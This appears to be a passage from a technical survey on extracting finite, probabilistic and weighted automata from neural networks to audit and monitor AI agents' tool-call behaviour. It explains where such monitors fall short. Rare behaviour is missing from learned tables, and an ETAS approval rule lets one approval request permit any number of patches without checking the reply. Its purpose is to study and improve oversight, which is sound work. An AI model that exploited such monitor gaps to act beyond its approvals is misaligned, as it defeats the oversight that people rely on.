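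One advantage of so simple a construction is that we can calculate how much data it needs. If there are $r$ possible transitions, and each appears in at least a share $p$ of independent runs, the table contains all of them with probability $1 - \delta$ after

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

runs. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 693 runs. The formula ignores the last step of the construction, which may delete a transition that occurred only once. Rare behaviour, which often interests an auditor most, is therefore the likeliest to be missing.

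A table of past behaviour can also be used to restrict new behaviour. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) compiles harmless runs into an automaton that blocks other sequences of tool calls, but this makes 2.0% of harmless tasks fail.

### Monitors compiled from written rules

If someone can state the requirement, software can turn it into an automaton without any training data. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for agent systems in which developers write rules about the order of operations, such as requiring an agent to request approval before it applies a patch to a code repository. The compiler tries to prove that the program always obeys each rule. Where it can't, it leaves a finite-state monitor in place, which rejects any requested operation that would break the rule.

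The monitor for this rule needs three states: "no approval requested", "approval requested" and "violated". It is exact by construction, and because every state has a plain meaning, it is easier to read than any learned automaton.

However, the monitor is exact only for the rule as written, which may not be the requirement the developer had in mind. Tan and colleagues' ordering rule restricts only the first patch, so a single approval request permits any number of patches afterwards. The rule also covers only the request for approval, not the reply. In their example, a separate line of the program checks whether the person agreed.

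Written rules cover only failures that someone anticipated, and they provide no estimate of risk. An auditor can use them to supplement a learned monitor, as in the rule checks of Huang and colleagues, but not to replace it.

### Keeping graded outputs

A monitor outputs a risk score, but even if each state has a risk value, a deterministic automaton can output at most as many distinct scores as it has states.

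Suppose a monitor's score after $k$ failed steps is $1 - 0.9^k$, which gives 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and so on towards 1. A deterministic finite automaton can't match every score exactly, because it has finitely many states and the scores never repeat. To stay within 0.05 of every score, it has to count failures until the remaining scores all lie within 0.1 of each other. This happens at $k = 22$, so it needs 23 states, for counts from 0 to 22.

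A probabilistic automaton matches the scores exactly with two states, "sound" and "broken". It starts in "sound", and each failed step moves it to "broken" with probability 0.1, where it stays. After $k$ failures, the probability of being in "broken" is $1 - 0.9^k$.

The drawback is that a run no longer follows a single path. After three failures, the automaton is in "sound" with probability 0.729 and in "broken" with probability 0.271, so an auditor can't point to the state in which something went wrong. Checking rules is also harder, because visiting every state is no longer enough. Azaria Paz proved that, for probabilistic automata of this kind, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some string has a score above a given threshold.

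### Probabilities over clusters

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, extract a model that uses probabilities but still follows a single path. They group a network's hidden states with k-means and record each text as the sequence of clusters the network passes through, followed by its label. Then they build a prefix tree from these sequences and merge nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for what comes next. The probabilities describe which cluster or label will follow, so a known sequence of clusters always leads to one state.

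The method predicts the network's answer by running the network on a text, following its clusters through the automaton and calculating the probability of eventually reaching each label. For one film review, the probabilities were 85% for "positive" and 15% for "negative".

The extraction method starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton reaches the fidelity the user wants. A separate test counted the states of automata extracted from GRUs with different numbers of clusters. The top row shows the smallest possible count, with one state for the start, one for each cluster and one for each of the two labels.

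| Clusters | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tomita grammars | 5 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Balanced parentheses | 5 | 10 | 26 | 15 | 13 |
| Short film reviews | 5 | 11 | 18 | 12 | 48 |
| IMDB film reviews | 5 | 46 | 46 | 567 | 1,505 |

When the automaton has the smallest possible number of states, its state depends only on the latest cluster. This happens for balanced parentheses with ten clusters, where the automaton has half as many states as with six. For the IMDB reviews, the automaton became far too large to read, and adding clusters did not always improve fidelity.

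With a target of 99% fidelity and a limit of 400 seconds, the automata agreed with the networks on 92–93% of the short reviews and 86–95% of the IMDB reviews. L* timed out on both. The short reviews contain 20,995 different words, and L* needs a table row for every word after each prefix that may become a state. L* finished on the Tomita grammars and balanced parentheses, where its fidelity was about three percentage points higher on average.

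The results on text are less impressive than they look, because the two methods have different inputs. L*'s automaton predicts the network's answer from the words, while the automaton of Dong and colleagues receives clusters of the network's hidden states. The network's answer depends only on its last hidden state, so the last cluster reveals much of it. An auditor also can't use this automaton without running the network. The clusters have no names, so someone has to read the texts that produced "cluster 0, then cluster 1" to find out what it means.

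The automaton's probabilities can help detect texts altered to fool the network, which plain accept-or-reject answers can't do. Dong and colleagues flagged texts for which the automaton only slightly favoured the network's answer over the alternative. With eight or ten clusters, this method distinguished altered reviews from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.85 on the short reviews and 0.92 to 0.93 on IMDB.

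### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton uses the same matrix multiplication as a probabilistic one, but its entries can be any real numbers, including negative ones. This makes it possible to calculate one from a network's scores, using a table like the one in L* with scores in place of 0s and 1s. For the monitor that outputs $1 - 0.9^k$, part of the table looks like this:

| Failures so far | No more | One more | Two more |
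|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 0.3439 |

L* creates a state for each distinct row, and here no two rows are ever equal. But the last row is 1.9 times the middle row minus 0.9 times the top row, and all further rows are linear combinations of the same two. The number of rows needed to produce all the others is the table's rank, here two, and it equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton.

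Spectral extraction uses this fact. It queries the network to fill a finite part of the table, then uses a singular value decomposition to approximate that part with a table of lower rank. The user chooses the rank, which sets the number of states. Stéphane Ayache, Rémi Eyraud and Noé Goudian applied this approach to recurrent networks. The method doesn't need the hidden states, but a table built from short strings may give a poor approximation on long ones.

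Takamasa Okudono and colleagues introduced regression-based extraction, which uses the network's hidden states. It adapts L* to weighted automata and has to find strings on which the automaton's score differs from the network's. To guide this search, it fits a function that predicts the automaton's vector of weights from the network's hidden state. The search can skip regions where the prediction is close to a vector it has already explored. Weiss and colleagues' partition of the hidden states similarly guides the search for counterexamples to a DFA.

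Weighted automata are the hardest of these models to read. Their weights can be negative, such as −0.9, so they can't be read as probabilities. Each state is only one coordinate of a vector, so its label has no meaning on its own. An approximate automaton can also produce a risk score below 0 or above 1. Weighted automata suit an auditor who needs a compact numerical model for calculations more than one who wants to follow a run step by step.

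### Inputs without a finite alphabet

All the models so far need a finite list of symbols, but many networks take numbers as input, such as a temperature or a price. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* labels transitions with intervals instead of symbols. The user first divides the possible inputs into a few classes, for example negative and non-negative numbers. If three recorded sequences begin with 1.4, 1.9 and 3.4, they share a transition labelled with the interval from 1.4 to 3.4. The method then merges automaton states when the network's hidden states for them are similar, widening the intervals as it merges.

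The user can do some checking before any merging. If two recorded sequences go through the same classes but the network produces different outputs for them, the classes are too coarse and the user has to divide them further.

The automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepts. It may also accept sequences that the network rejects, and it may reject sequences that the network accepts but that weren't recorded. An auditor who shows that the automaton obeys a rule therefore can't conclude that the network does too.

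The method scored perfectly on versions of the seven Tomita grammars that replace 0s and 1s with numbers from −10 to 10. The automata for these grammars have one to four states, not counting sinks. Only the sign of each number affects whether a sequence belongs to the language, so dividing the inputs at zero reduces the task to the two-symbol version. The experiments don't show how well the method would work if nobody knew the right division.

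The readability of interval labels depends on the number of inputs. An interval for a single temperature is as clear as a symbol, and perhaps clearer, but a vector needs one interval per entry. The records that Huang and colleagues feed to their projection have 4,096 entries, so without the learned event types each transition would need 4,096 intervals.
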